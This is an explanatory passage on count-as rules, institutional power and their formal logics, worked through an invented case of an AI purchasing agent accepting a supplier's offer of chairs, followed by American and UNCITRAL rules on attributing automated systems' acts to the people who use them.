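# When an AI agent's action counts as signing, promising or voting

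## What it means for one act to count as another

Some acts exist only because people follow rules under which one thing counts as another. Ink on paper counts as a signature, a few spoken words count as a promise, and a raised hand counts as a vote. Philosophers and lawyers developed the theory of such acts with humans in mind. AI agents (software that uses an AI model to act for someone) can now do the clicking, typing and sending that people do to sign, promise and vote, but the same rules may not give the same results for them.

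From here on, this report uses an invented purchase as its example. A firm that runs conference halls uses an AI agent to do its buying. The firm is the agent's deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it for its own purposes. One night, when the firm needs seats for a new hall and nobody there is watching the agent, it finds a supplier and clicks "I agree" beneath the supplier's terms of sale. It then replies to the supplier's offer of 500 chairs at £60 each with an email that begins "We accept". In the morning the supplier starts loading a lorry. What has to be true for the firm to have bought the chairs?

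A complete record of that night's events on the two companies' computers would contain a click, a time, and a string of characters that passed from one machine to another. The record alone would not settle whether there was a debt of £30,000.

### Brute facts and institutional facts

The click is a brute fact, one that holds without any institution. The firm's debt, if there is one, is an institutional fact, which holds only under an institution's rules. The American philosopher John Searle, who made the two terms famous, contrasts the distance from the earth to the sun with the fact that Bill Clinton was president in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). People need language and a unit such as miles to state the distance, but the distance would be there without them. Nobody could be president without rules for electing and swearing in presidents.

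Institutional facts depend on human agreement, but they are not matters of opinion. Searle (2018) gives the example of a $20 bill, which is money only because people accept it as money, though its value is not just the holder's opinion. Similarly, if the firm owes £30,000, it owes that amount even if its finance director sincerely believes otherwise.

Searle drew on Elizabeth Anscombe. In *On Brute Facts* (1958), she argued that, in the context of our institutions, her owing the grocer for potatoes consists only in her having ordered them, his having delivered them and his having sent a bill. She also treated "brute" as a relative term. Carting potatoes to a house and leaving them there is brute compared with supplying them (if the grocer had arranged for a stranger to take them away again, he would not have supplied her). That he supplied her is brute compared with her owing him, which in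 turn is brute compared with her being solvent. The agent's purchase of the chairs has the same layers. The request its software sends to a web server is brute compared with agreeing to the supplier's terms, which in turn is brute compared with being in debt.

Anscombe held that what ordinarily amounts to a transaction is one, "unless a special context gives it a different character", and she thought that nobody could list all such contexts in advance. An order for potatoes, a delivery and a bill ordinarily amount to a sale. If they are part of a scene in an amateur film, there is no sale, even if the person who ordered the potatoes later eats them. But if she can't pay because she has lost everything and gone to prison, she still owes the money. Clicking "I agree" and emailing "We accept" ordinarily amount to buying. If software does this while the staff sleep, the case may be like the film,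 and the firm has bought nothing. Or it may be like the prison, a misfortune after which the firm still owes the money. Anscombe offered no general test for telling the two apart, and it is hard to see what one would look like. Institutions settle such cases with specific rules.

### X counts as Y in context C

Searle called these rules constitutive and gave them the standard form "X counts as Y in context C". This reference calls them count-as rules. In one of his examples, X is a banknote that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has issued, Y is money, and C is the United States. In the case of the chairs, X is the click with its email, Y is acceptance of the supplier's offer, and C is the contract law that governs the sale. The context matters because the same click on a training copy of the supplier's website would count as nothing.

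Rules of this form stack, because the Y of one rule can serve as the X of the next. In Searle's example, uttering a certain sentence counts as making a promise, making certain promises counts as undertaking a legal obligation, and undertaking certain obligations counts as getting married. For the firm, sending the email counts as accepting, accepting an open offer counts as making a contract, and making this contract counts as taking on a debt of £30,000. Two people who disagree about whether an AI agent's act "counts" may therefore be thinking of different steps without noticing.

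The phrase "counts as" also leaves out who does the counting. Hindriks points out in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology* that this is always the group of people who sustain the institution. So the supplier can't turn an email into an acceptance just by taking it for one.

Regulative rules, by contrast, require, permit or forbid conduct that could exist without them, and they are naturally phrased as imperatives, such as "Drive on the right." People could drive before anyone made that rule, but they could not play chess before there were rules of chess. If the firm's purchasing policy is "Get three quotes for anything over £10,000" and the agent got only one, the agent has breached a regulative rule, but the firm may still have bought the chairs. An act that falls short of a count-as rule does not breach it, but fails to produce the result. Hindriks notes Searle's remark that it is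 not easy to see how anyone could even violate the rule that defines checkmate. A player who leaves the enemy king an escape square has done nothing wrong, and the game goes on. The sociologist Anthony Giddens thought these were two aspects of every rule rather than two kinds of rule, but the difference between breaking a rule and getting no result holds on either view.

The other precursor of Searle's distinction is a 1955 article by John Rawls. As Hindriks summarises it, rules of thumb generalise from past decisions, whereas the rules that define a practice come before the acts that fall under them, so nobody can steal a base where there is no baseball. In *The Background of Constitutive Rules*, Lorini and Żełaniec (2018) found the idea in a lecture that Czesław Znamierowski, a young Polish legal scholar, gave in Lwów in 1923. He called such rules "construction norms" and also used chess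 to explain them, but he wrote in Polish, and Searle's 1964 essay on the subject did not mention him.

### Power, permission and ability

Count-as rules give some people, but not others, institutional power, which is the ability to change institutional facts. Hart (1972), in *Bentham on Legal Powers*, restates the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's definition of the legal form of this power. On this definition, someone holds a legal power if they can change another person's legal position by choosing to do a certain thing, and the other person has a matching liability to undergo the change. The supplier's offer gives the firm such a power. By accepting, the firm can bind the supplier to deliver at £60 a chair, even if the supplier has privately changed its mind about the price.

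Ordinary legal English uses the word "power" loosely. Lawyers speak of a minister's or a judge's powers, but Hart observes that they more often say "right", "capacity" or "competence" when a private person makes a will or a contract. Jeremy Bentham analysed a constable's "power of arrest" as essentially a permission to lay hands on a suspect where the general rule forbids people to lay hands on each other. A permission is only the absence of a prohibition. Ability differs from both power and permission because it is whatever a party can bring about in practice, regardless of the rules.

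A person can have the power to sign a cheque, permission to sign it, or the ability to produce it, without having the other two. Suppose a tennis club's bank honours only cheques signed by the treasurer, Ruth. The committee forbids her to sign anything until the accounts are finished, and in the same week she breaks her wrist. Ruth still has the power to draw on the club's account, because a cheque she signed would be valid, but she has no permission to sign one and, for now, no ability to. The committee then tells the club secretary, Tom, that he may sign for the new nets. Nobody informs the bank, and the cheque book is in Ruth's desk, to which Tom has no key, so he has permission but neither the power nor the ability. Ruth's nephew, who is staying with her, knows where she keeps the key and can copy her handwriting. He can produce a cheque that a hurried cashier will pay, but he has no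 power to draw on the account and no permission to try.

Some institutions have a settled doctrine that separates power from permission. According to Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich's *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, a priest who leaves the priesthood under canon law keeps his sacramental powers and loses only the permission to exercise them. A sacrament he performs can therefore take effect even though he does wrong by performing it. Permission without power is more common. For example, people may smoke in some places without an institution first giving them any power.

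Software makes ability, permission and power easy to confuse. Sileno and colleagues observe that computer systems generally treat permission to do something on the system as the same thing as power to do it, as in the database command that "grants" a user a "privilege". When the firm's administrator "gives the agent permission" to send mail from the purchasing account, the agent gets an ability. Whether the firm has allowed it to order 500 chairs depends on what people at the firm decided and told it, and whether its email can bind the firm depends on the law. If the administrator added "Never order without asking" to the agent's instructions, the agent would lose the permission but keep the ability, and quite possibly the power.

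### Void acts and hollow acts

*How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin's classic study of how institutional acts go wrong, begins from the observation that people use some sentences to do things, not to describe them. Austin wrote of saying "I do" at a wedding, "I am not reporting on a marriage: I am indulging in it." The agent's "We accept" is the same type of sentence, since it does not report an acceptance that took place elsewhere. Austin also thought people could perform such acts without words, as when a racegoer bets by putting a coin in a betting machine.

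He held that such an act goes smoothly only if there is an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, the people and circumstances suit it, and everyone taking part carries it out correctly and completely. Many procedures are also meant for people with certain thoughts or intentions, in which case the participants must actually have them and act accordingly afterwards.

If the procedure does not exist, the wrong person attempts it, or it is carried out incorrectly or incompletely, the act misfires and is void. Austin's examples include a wedding conducted by the ship's purser instead of the captain, a groom who already has a wife, and a bet announced after the race is over. A void act can still have consequences. The groom has not married, but he has committed bigamy. If only the thoughts, intentions or later conduct are missing, Austin calls the failure an abuse, and the act is hollow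 but still performed. Someone who says "I promise" without intending to keep the promise has still promised.

In the chair example, the acceptance misfires if the supplier's offer lapsed on Monday and the agent replied on Tuesday, or if the email never left the outbox. If the firm's owner instead set the agent to work intending never to pay, the acceptance is an abuse, but the firm has still bought the chairs. The supplier can therefore sue on the contract after an abuse but not after a misfire, which creates no contract.

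It therefore matters whether a missing state of mind voids an act or leaves it binding. Austin distrusted the idea that promising is an inward act which the words merely report. He quoted Hippolytus, in Euripides' play, who protests that his tongue swore but his heart did not, and he thought that this reasoning gives an excuse to bigamists and to people who refuse to pay their bets. A firm that says "the software agreed, we didn't" is making a similar excuse, but its case is more complicated because Hippolytus swore with his own tongue and the software is not part of the firm in that way.

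Still, a promise does seem to misfire if the speaker fails to meet certain mental conditions. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, listed the conditions under which saying "I hereby promise" makes a promise. The speaker must be conscious, must be speaking seriously and must know what he is doing; he must not be under hypnosis, acting in a play or telling a joke. Combined with Austin's account, this means that a speaker must know he is making a promise but need not intend to keep it. An AI agent that has no intentions of any kind would be no worse off than a liar in lacking the intention to keep its promise, but it might fail to meet the requirement of knowing that it is making one. These are conditions for promising in ordinary English, though, and an institution can require more or less.

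### Four questions for every act

The same four questions apply to a signature, a promise, a contract or a vote: what conduct the rules require, who may perform it, what state of mind must accompany it, and whose act it then is. Legal theory has long had a similar scheme, which Sileno and colleagues take from Hart. It describes any legal power by its holder's qualifications, the manner and form of its exercise, and the range of rights and duties it can alter. Manner and form correspond to the question about conduct, while qualifications and range both concern who may act. State of mind and ownership of the act need separate questions here because an AI agent can do exactly what the rules require when it is unclear whether any mind was behind the conduct, or whose.

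Conduct is usually the easiest to settle. Institutions have accepted ink, seals, raised hands and coins in slots, and nothing about a click itself disqualifies it.

The question of who may act is harder. Searle could train his dog, Tarski, to come when called but not to vote. He explained that voting exists only for creatures that can represent one thing as counting as another, which requires language. That reason applies less clearly to software that drafts and answers contracts, but institutions seldom grant powers on the basis of linguistic skill. As COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, explains, legal powers generally depend on the capacity of the person who exercises them, and a minor is too young to marry, however well they understand marriage. Often the power comes from another right, as when someone can sell a car because they own it.

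State of mind is a problem in the chair purchase partly because the manager set up the agent weeks earlier. The manager wanted seats for the hall, but nobody at the firm had in mind these chairs, this supplier or the terms beneath the "I agree" button. The manager's intention may satisfy a rule that requires only a general intention to buy, but not one that requires someone at the firm to know of the particular bargain.

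Attribution is the step by which rules treat an act as a particular person's. One person's conduct can count as another's. Sileno and colleagues give the example of a department in which a secretary's signature counts as the employer's. Attribution also changes what else a court must ask. If the court treats the click as the firm's own act, done with a tool as a person signs with a pen, then the firm must be entitled to buy chairs, which firms plainly are. If it treats the click as the act of something separate from the firm, it has to ask where that something got the power to bind the firm.

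## How count-as rules are stated in logic

The English formula "X counts as Y in context C" leaves open what one may infer from it. For example, if a click counts as accepting an offer, it is unclear whether a click under threat does too, or whether the click also counts as making a contract when accepting does. In 1996 the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave the first answers in the form of axioms, in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*. Grossi and Jones, in *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals*, credit that paper with prompting essentially all the later logics of count-as rules.

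### "A counts as B in institution s"

Jones and Sergot write A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution s". A and B stand for states of affairs, such as "the agent has clicked 'I agree'" and "the firm has accepted the offer". The subscript s is needed because an act that marries a couple in one institution may have no effect in another.

The "if A then B" of elementary logic can't express a count-as rule. It is true whenever A is false, so "if the agent clicks, the firm owes £30,000" is true on every night when the agent stays idle. It would be just as true with any other consequence, so it expresses no link between the click and the debt. It also supports inferences that count-as rules do not. From "if A then B", one can infer "if A and C, then B" and "if A, then B or C", whatever C is.

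*A Convention-based Approach to Agent Communication Languages* (Jones and Parent, 2007) gives a counterexample to each inference. Suppose a yellow flag indicates, in some signalling code, that a ship is carrying explosives. It would be odd to conclude that the flag indicates that the ship is carrying either explosives or injured passengers. And a registrar who goes through a marriage ceremony under duress has done everything the rule mentions, but this may not count as marrying the couple.

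Jones and Sergot therefore gave ⇒ₛ its own axioms:

- If two descriptions are logically equivalent, either can replace the other on the left or the right of the arrow. Wording makes no difference.
- If A ⇒ₛ B and A ⇒ₛ C, then A ⇒ₛ (B and C). If the agent's email counts as agreeing to the price and also as agreeing to the delivery date, it counts as agreeing to both.
- If A ⇒ₛ B and C ⇒ₛ B, then (A or C) ⇒ₛ B. If a click counts as acceptance and so does a signed letter, a supplier who knows that one of them arrived need not find out which.
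- If A ⇒ₛ B and B ⇒ₛ C, then A ⇒ₛ C. If clicking counts as accepting and accepting counts as contracting, clicking counts as contracting.

According to Grossi and Jones, later logicians have hardly disputed any of these except the last.

The axioms relate rules to one another, but they don't let us derive a fact from a rule. Jones and Sergot therefore added an operator, Dₛ, where Dₛ A means roughly that A holds according to institution s. Two principles connect it to the arrow. First, if A ⇒ₛ B, then Dₛ(if A then B), so every count-as rule is also a constraint of the institution. Second, if A ⇒ₛ B and A is the case, then Dₛ A, so any fact to which the institution has attached a result also holds for the institution. Together, a rule A ⇒ₛ B and the fact A give Dₛ B, but never B on its own. Institutions can therefore disagree without contradiction, as when a couple is married according to a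 church but unmarried according to the state.

Every count-as rule implies a constraint, but a constraint can hold without a count-as rule behind it. The supplier may require every trade customer to have a tax number. "If trade customer, then tax number" is then a constraint of its system, but it isn't a count-as rule, because becoming a customer doesn't create a tax number.

The remaining piece is an operator for action. Eᵢ A means that i brings it about that A. If i brings A about, then A is the case, and nobody brings about what would be true whatever anyone did. The operator leaves out when i acted and by what means. With it, Jones and Sergot could define institutional power. As Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, restate the definition, i has the power to produce B by way of A if

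Eᵢ A ⇒ₛ Eᵢ B

When agent i brings about A, that counts in institution s as i bringing about B. For example, when a registrar says certain words, that counts as marrying the couple.

This definition explains why a person does not gain a power by getting its holder to use it. Suppose a priest has the power to marry people by performing a ritual, and an uncle gets the priest to perform it. The couple are then married, but we would not say that the uncle has the power to marry people. "The uncle brings it about that the priest performs the ritual" entails "the priest performs the ritual", so if one could freely add conditions to the left of the arrow, the uncle's influence would itself count as a way of marrying the couple. Jones and Sergot's logic does not allow that step. Similarly, a supplier that hid text in its web page to steer the firm's agent into clicking "I agree" would have caused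 the click but would not have the power to accept offers for the firm.

The axioms for E don't rule out i being a piece of software. Sergot remarks, in a chapter on normative positions, that someone may bring something about unintentionally, though he adds that the right reading depends on which version of the logic one adopts. Jones and Parent adopt a version with an extra axiom, which says that i attempts whatever i brings about. An AI agent satisfies this axiom only if "attempt" has a fairly weak meaning, such as acting towards a goal. The formula is therefore less neutral about minds than it looks, and someone who thinks that software can't attempt anything should question this axiom before the count-as rule.

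### Classification and constitution

Jones and Sergot specified how ⇒ₛ behaves but did not define it. In *The Many Faces of Counts-as* (2008) and several earlier papers, Davide Grossi, John-Jules Meyer and Frank Dignum instead asked what people mean by "counts as", and found more than one meaning. In the weakest, which they call classification, A counts as B in a context if B holds in every situation in that context in which A holds. In constitution, which is much stronger, "if A then B" must itself be one of the rules that define the context, all those rules must hold throughout the context, and at least one of them must fail in every situation outside it.

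They also described two notions of intermediate strength. One is classification with the added condition that A does not imply B everywhere, and the other requires B to be a newly introduced concept.

Suppose an online marketplace has the rule "An order from a registered account is the account holder's order," and the conference firm gives its AI agent the login to its registered account. In every situation that the rule book governs, an order that the agent sends from that account is the firm's order. It therefore counts as the firm's order by classification, but not by constitution, because no rule in the book mentions AI agents. A finance director who protests that no rule lets software order chairs is right about constitution, but the firm still has to pay. To stop such orders, the marketplace would have to amend the rule about accounts, because it has no rule about AI agents to repeal.

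The two approaches also differ in how a fact leads to a result. For Jones and Sergot, the click and the rule together give "accepted, according to s". For Grossi and his colleagues, they give "accepted" outright, but only in situations where the rules are in force. That condition excludes a click on the supplier's training site. To exclude it in Jones and Sergot's notation, one has to write "on the live site" into A. Searle's C is thus split between the subscript and the conditions on the left, and anyone drafting such a rule has to decide which parts of it go in each.

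Neither definition accounts for time. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* contrasts "bikes count as vehicles", which looks like a definition of a term, with the rule that raising a hand at an auction counts as making a bid, where raising the hand seems to create something new. The firm's purchase is like the bid. The debt starts at a certain moment and continues after the click, but "in every situation where A holds, B holds" doesn't express either fact.

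### The chair purchase, line by line

Let i be the AI agent, j the firm, and s the contract law that governs the sale. "Click" is short for the click together with its email, "buyer" for the agent's role as the firm's buyer, "live" for the fact that all this happens on the real sales site, and "open" for the fact that the supplier's offer still stands. Suppose, for now, that s contains three rules:

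1. (Eᵢ click and buyer and live) ⇒ₛ Eⱼ accept
2. (Eⱼ accept and open) ⇒ₛ contract
3. contract ⇒ₛ debt

Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, also include roles in their rules, and they distinguish "counts as" from causation. The click causes a message to reach the supplier's server whatever role the agent has, but it counts as the firm's acceptance only because of the agent's role.

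That night the agent clicked, it was the firm's buyer, and the site was live. Rule 1 attaches a result to those facts, so s recognises them. Every count-as rule is also a constraint of s, so it follows that Dₛ(Eⱼ accept). It is already a fact of contract law that the offer was open, so Dₛ(open). Rule 2 then gives Dₛ(contract), and rule 3 gives Dₛ(debt).

Rules 2 and 3 chain directly by the last of the four axioms, so accepting an open offer counts as taking on the debt. Rules 1 and 2 do not chain directly, because rule 2 requires an open offer and rule 1 does not establish that there is one. The derivation therefore has to use the facts that s recognises.

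Taking away one element at a time shows how much depends on it.

| What is missing | How that could happen | What still follows | What no longer follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The click | The email sticks in the outbox | The offer is open | Acceptance, contract, debt |
| The role | The software belongs to a former employee who kept the password | Someone's software clicked | Acceptance by the firm, contract, debt |
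| The live site | The agent is on the training copy | The agent clicked | Acceptance, contract, debt |
| The open offer | The offer lapsed on Monday and the agent replied on Tuesday | The firm sent an acceptance | Contract, debt |
| Rule 1 | Contract law has no rule that covers clicks by software | Every brute fact of the night | Acceptance, contract, debt |

We cannot derive in any of these cases that the firm does *not* owe the money. The debt cannot be derived in this way, but the firm might owe it for another reason, for example if its staff unload the chairs the next day and put them out in the hall. Lawyers likewise distinguish failing to prove a contract from proving that there was none.

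The row about the role depends on how one models power. For Jones and Sergot, having a power means that a rule gives one's act the effect, so without the power there is no effect. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026), by contrast, the changes that the policy prescribes occur whoever acts, and power is used only to assess whether the act was legitimate.

Rule 1 also departs from the formula for power because the doer changes from the agent on the left to the firm on the right. The right side could instead be Eᵢ accept, meaning that the agent itself accepts, but another rule would then have to attribute the result to the firm. Logicians have written such rules for human representatives.

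### Exceptions

Suppose a criminal has broken into the firm's network and is forcing the agent to click, and that contract law makes an exception for this. Jones and Sergot's axioms do not let anyone infer the rule "a forced click counts as acceptance" from "a click counts as acceptance". But with both of the principles for Dₛ in place, the unwanted result Dₛ(Eⱼ accept) still follows in their 1996 system, because a forced click is still a click and rule 1 applies as before. In a classical logic, a new fact never removes an old conclusion.

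One way to repair rule 1 is to add conditions such as "nobody is forcing the agent", "this is not a test" and "this is not a scene in a film", though Anscombe thought that such a list would never be complete. Another is to use a logic in which new facts can overturn conclusions. Governatori and Rotolo use one called defeasible logic in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*. Their example of an exception is an auction, where raising a hand may count as bidding, but raising a hand and scratching one's head does not.

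A theory in defeasible logic has facts, strict rules, defeasible rules and a ranking of conflicting rules by strength. The conclusion of a strict rule is as certain as its premises, while contrary evidence can overturn a defeasible rule. The theory may also have "defeaters", which can block a conclusion but never establish one. Establishing B by a defeasible rule requires an applicable rule for B. The opposite of B must also not be certain, and each applicable rule for the opposite must be weaker than some applicable rule for B.

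Grossi and Jones illustrate this with a wedding at which the couple are threatening to kill the officer. Under one rule, the officer's words make the couple married. Under a higher-ranking rule, the same words do not make them married if spoken under a threat of death. Adding the threat to the facts therefore reverses the conclusion that the couple are married.

In the chair purchase, the firm might have told the supplier in advance that any order over £10,000 needs a manager's countersignature. Suppose the law of the sale then contains these rules:

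- The agent's click counts as the firm's acceptance.
- The agent's click, after such a notice, does not count as acceptance.
- The agent's click, after such a notice but with a manager's countersignature, counts as acceptance.

Each rule outranks the one above it. On the night, the notice had been sent and the managers were asleep, so there is no acceptance. If a manager had woken and countersigned, there would be. If the first two rules were unranked, neither acceptance nor non-acceptance would follow, roughly as when two companies have sent each other incompatible terms and done nothing more.

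Governatori and Rotolo work through a longer chain. In their example, a company may ship goods only after its finance department has prepared the invoice, but for normal orders finance can delegate this job to the shipping department. When a shipping clerk signs an invoice, the signature means that the shipping department has checked it, and a checked invoice counts as ready. Because finance delegated the task, an invoice that shipping has made ready is also one that finance has made ready, so the goods can leave. For special orders, an exception overrides both the delegation rule and the rule that a checked invoice is ready, and somebody in finance has to sign. The signing rule is a schema with a blank for the role, so the same derivation would work unchanged if the company gave the clerk's role to an AI agent.

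The logic also tracks who brought about a result. If i has brought about A, and A alone counts as B, then i has brought about B. But if A counts as B only together with some fact that i did not help bring about, one can conclude that B holds but not that i brought it about. The firm's contract depends partly on an offer that the supplier made and left open, so one can prove that the contract exists without being able to prove, by the same steps, that any one party made it. A court's rules may therefore not identify a single party as the maker of the contract.

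A computer can work out everything that follows from such a theory in time proportional to the theory's size, so a firm could apply the rules before its agent clicks. Defeasible logic also improves on Jones and Sergot by letting a drafter add an exception without rewriting the rule. But the firm could only apply rules and exceptions that somebody had written down, so Anscombe's worry still applies to exceptions that nobody thought of.

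### Objections to the formula

The philosopher Barry Smith argued that for some institutional objects, nothing fills the place of X in "X counts as Y". Most money consists of bank balances, not banknotes, and no physical object counts as a balance. Searle had proposed the magnetic traces on a bank's computer disks as the X, but Smith replied that the traces only record the money. Searle later accepted this, and in *Making the Social World* (2010) he treated "X counts as Y" as one form of a more general operation, in which people create a status by representing it as existing.

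The logical version of the formula largely avoids this objection because its A is a state of affairs, so no object has to turn into the firm's debt. But Smith's distinction between money and the record of money matters a lot for software, which produces records all the time. Suppose a bug writes "500 chairs, confirmed" into the supplier's database on a night when the agent did nothing. Under the three rules above, the entry is false and the firm owes nothing. If the firm and the supplier had agreed that a confirmed entry counts as an order, the entry would be the A of that rule, and the firm might have bought the chairs. English land law has a rule of this second type, under which being registered as owner can give legal title even to someone who would not otherwise have it. Whether the rules treat a machine's entry as evidence or as the act itself therefore has to be settled before asking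 whether the entry is accurate.

Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala raised a different objection to the formula in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (2015). They argued that count-as rules are really regulative rules with a convenient name added. The Danish jurist Alf Ross had made a similar point in 1957 with an invented Pacific tribe, in which anyone who eats the chief's food becomes *tû-tû*, and anyone who is *tû-tû* must undergo purification. One could drop the word and say that anyone who eats the chief's food must undergo purification. Ross thought that "claim" works the same way in the law of loans. If a loan creates a claim, and a claim requires payment on the due date, then a loan requires payment on the due date.

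On Ross's view, the middle word serves to reduce the number of rules. If there are four ways of accepting an offer and six legal consequences of a contract, linking each way to each consequence takes 24 rules. With "contract" as the middle word, it takes ten, four linking the ways of accepting to "contract" and six linking "contract" to the consequences.

Searle replied to Hindriks and Guala that their reduction leaves out the status itself, along with the rights and obligations that people recognise in whoever or whatever has it. He may be right about what institutions are, but the same facts give the firm the same duty to pay whether or not the rules include the middle term "contract". The term is useful when a drafter wants clicks by AI agents to count, because adding one rule then brings in all six consequences. Without the term, the drafter has to add six rules and may forget one.

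Brian Epstein's objection in *The Ant Trap* (2015) bears more directly on software. He distinguishes grounds, the facts that satisfy a rule, from anchors, the facts that put the rule in place. A note is a dollar bill because the right bureau issued it, and that fact is a ground. Anchors, such as legislation or general acceptance, make issue by that bureau the test. In his view, Searle's collective acceptance is at most an anchor, and not the only possible one.

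The left side of Jones and Sergot's arrow contains only grounds, and the formula leaves out how the rule came to belong to institution s. Emiliano Lorini and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a logic in which, as Grossi and Jones describe it, A counts as B in an institution only if every group of members, acting as members, accepts that A implies B. This condition suits a chess club better than contract law, because the people contract law governs have never heard of most of its rules.

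People arguing about AI agents often confuse grounds with anchors. "Nobody at the firm agreed to buy these chairs" is a claim about grounds. It shows that there is no debt only if the rule requires someone at the firm to have agreed to this particular purchase. "Nobody had AI agents in mind when they made the rule" is a claim about anchors, and it could be true even if the rule covers the click. A firm that is unhappy with the grounds can change its agent's role or send the supplier a notice, but if the problem is the rule, someone has to change the rule.

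### Rules that change rules

Rule 1 in the chair purchase was only an assumption. A legislature could make it true if another rule makes the legislature's act count as changing the law. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, treats changing rules as a social action that count-as rules make possible, like marrying or bidding.

King, Dignum and Jonker show how complicated this can get with an example in which a monarch enacts a law that all fences must be white, and parliament then retroactively repeals the monarch's power to enact laws. This also removes the fence law, because the act that created it no longer counts as an enactment. Institutions can also restrict retroactive changes based on their effects. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids those that would make people criminals for what they did in the past. The firm's debt is not a matter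 of criminal law, so a statute providing that orders by AI agents have counted since last January might create the debt months after the click. Grossi and Jones report some early formal models of how an institution adds or removes a count-as rule, but they list the subject as an open problem.

Private parties can make their own count-as rules. If a director of the firm signs an agreement with the supplier that orders from the purchasing account count as the firm's orders, that rule covers the orders the agent later places through the account. The case is different if the only such clause is in the terms beneath the "I agree" button, and only the agent has ever clicked it. The clause would make the click count as the firm's agreement, but it has no force until the firm has agreed to the terms, and the firm has agreed only if the click already counts. The supplier needs an earlier rule that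 does not depend on the click to give the clause force.

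## Whose act a machine's output is

Rule 1 of the chair purchase led straight from the agent's click to the firm's acceptance, but it combined two steps. With i for the AI agent and j for the firm, they are:

1a. (Eᵢ click and j uses i to buy) ⇒ₛ Eⱼ click

1b. (Eⱼ click and live) ⇒ₛ Eⱼ accept

Rule 1a is a rule of attribution that counts the agent's click as the firm's. Rule 1b belongs to ordinary contract law and would apply in the same way if a manager had clicked. Statutes on contracts made by software mostly deal with 1a and leave it to contract law whether the firm's click amounts to accepting anything.

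### Attribution and liability for harm

Suppose the agent sent so many requests to a small supplier's website while comparing prices that night that the site was down until morning. The supplier's claim for lost sales would be a claim for harm, so a court would ask how large the loss was and who had been careless. It might make the company that built the agent pay, even though that company wasn't the one buying chairs. A claim for the price of 500 chairs requires neither loss nor carelessness. The firm owes the £30,000 if the click was its act and the offer was open.

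UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model laws for international trade, also distinguishes attribution from liability in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Attribution identifies the person behind a system's output, and ordinarily comes before any rules on liability apply. UNCITRAL also separates attribution from the older problem of whether a message really came from its named sender. That problem involves choosing between two people, such as a firm and a thief who emails "We accept" from its account, whereas attributing an AI agent's output involves choosing between a person and a machine.

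### The American statutes

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a template for state legislatures from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an overview by the law firm Proskauer. UETA applies only to parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from their conduct.

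Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without an individual's review. The firm's AI agent easily fits this definition. (Whether it is also a legal agent, meaning someone with the legal power to bind another person, is a separate question.) In their comments, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool and reason that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, because a tool has no will of its own.

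The drafters had in mind software that could act only within its preset programming. But they thought AI might one day produce electronic agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. They did not say whether such software would still be a tool. A judge can hold that it is, but the drafters' reason for attributing its acts to the user gets weaker as the software makes more of the choices.

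Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". That wording is nearly circular on its own, but the comment explains it with three examples of purchase orders. The buyer types her name on the first, an employee with authority types it on the second, and a computer issues the third when stock data fall within limits the buyer has programmed. All three orders are attributable to the buyer. The drafters wanted to ensure that a record would be attributed to the person operating or programming a machine rather than to the machine itself.

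Section 9 treats the effect of the record as a separate question, to be settled by the context, the parties' agreement and other law, and so keeps rules 1a and 1b apart. It also lets a party prove attribution in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The supplier could use the login records of the firm's purchasing account to show that the order did not come from a thief.

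In their introduction, the drafters list attribution among the matters they leave to existing law, yet they also write that the Act makes clear that machines bind the people who use them. Both can be true if, as the drafters believed, existing law would already have attributed the same order to the buyer had it been made on paper. That is plausible for a stock program, which resembles a clerk filling in a form when the shelf is empty. An agent that picks the supplier and settles the price has no equally familiar paper counterpart.

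Under Section 14, electronic agents may form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what they did or looked at the terms. An electronic agent may also form a contract with an individual. Massachusetts enacted these rules almost word for word, as the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* shows. The chair purchase falls under the rule for two agents if the supplier's sales software made the offer, and under the rule for an agent and an individual if a salesperson did. In the comment, the drafters reject any argument that a contract fails because no human intended it at the moment of formation. They write that the intention contract law requires comes from "the programing and use of the machine".

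Congress passed the E-SIGN Act, the federal counterpart to UETA, in 2000. Its definition of an electronic agent, which OpenJurist reproduces, is nearly the same as UETA's but specifies the absence of human review "at the time of the action or response". So an agent can still meet the definition if a manager approved its shopping list on Monday or audited its orders on Friday.

Under the federal rule, nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", in the text that Justia carries. The rule is less useful than it looks, because the supplier must already have established attribution to rely on it. It does not supply rule 1a, so the supplier has to look to state law, usually section 9 and its treatment of the electronic agent as a tool.

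### UNCITRAL's Model Law

National laws differ on this, which can cause disputes. In *From Code to Consent*, Kern gives the example of a buyer whose AI agent orders parts from a seller abroad. The order is valid under the buyer's law, but the seller regrets the deal and invokes its own country's law, under which no autonomous system can make a binding declaration. UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law in July 2024 to reduce such differences, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December.

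Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without "the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The word "necessary" keeps a system within the definition even when someone supervises it. The article also covers "non-deterministic" systems, which may give different outputs for the same input, and so it covers AI agents. UNCITRAL avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might suggest that the system has a will of its own.

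Under article 5, a contract cannot be denied validity "on the sole ground" that no human reviewed or intervened in the actions that formed it. In the terms of defeasible logic, the article removes one exception that a court might otherwise have made. It is not a count-as rule, because it does not make a click count as an acceptance. The contract can still fail on any other ground. If the firm and the supplier had agreed that a manager must countersign large orders, article 5 would not validate a large order that lacked the countersignature.

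Rule 1a is in article 7, which has four paragraphs:

- Between the parties to a contract, any procedure that they have agreed on determines whose action it was.
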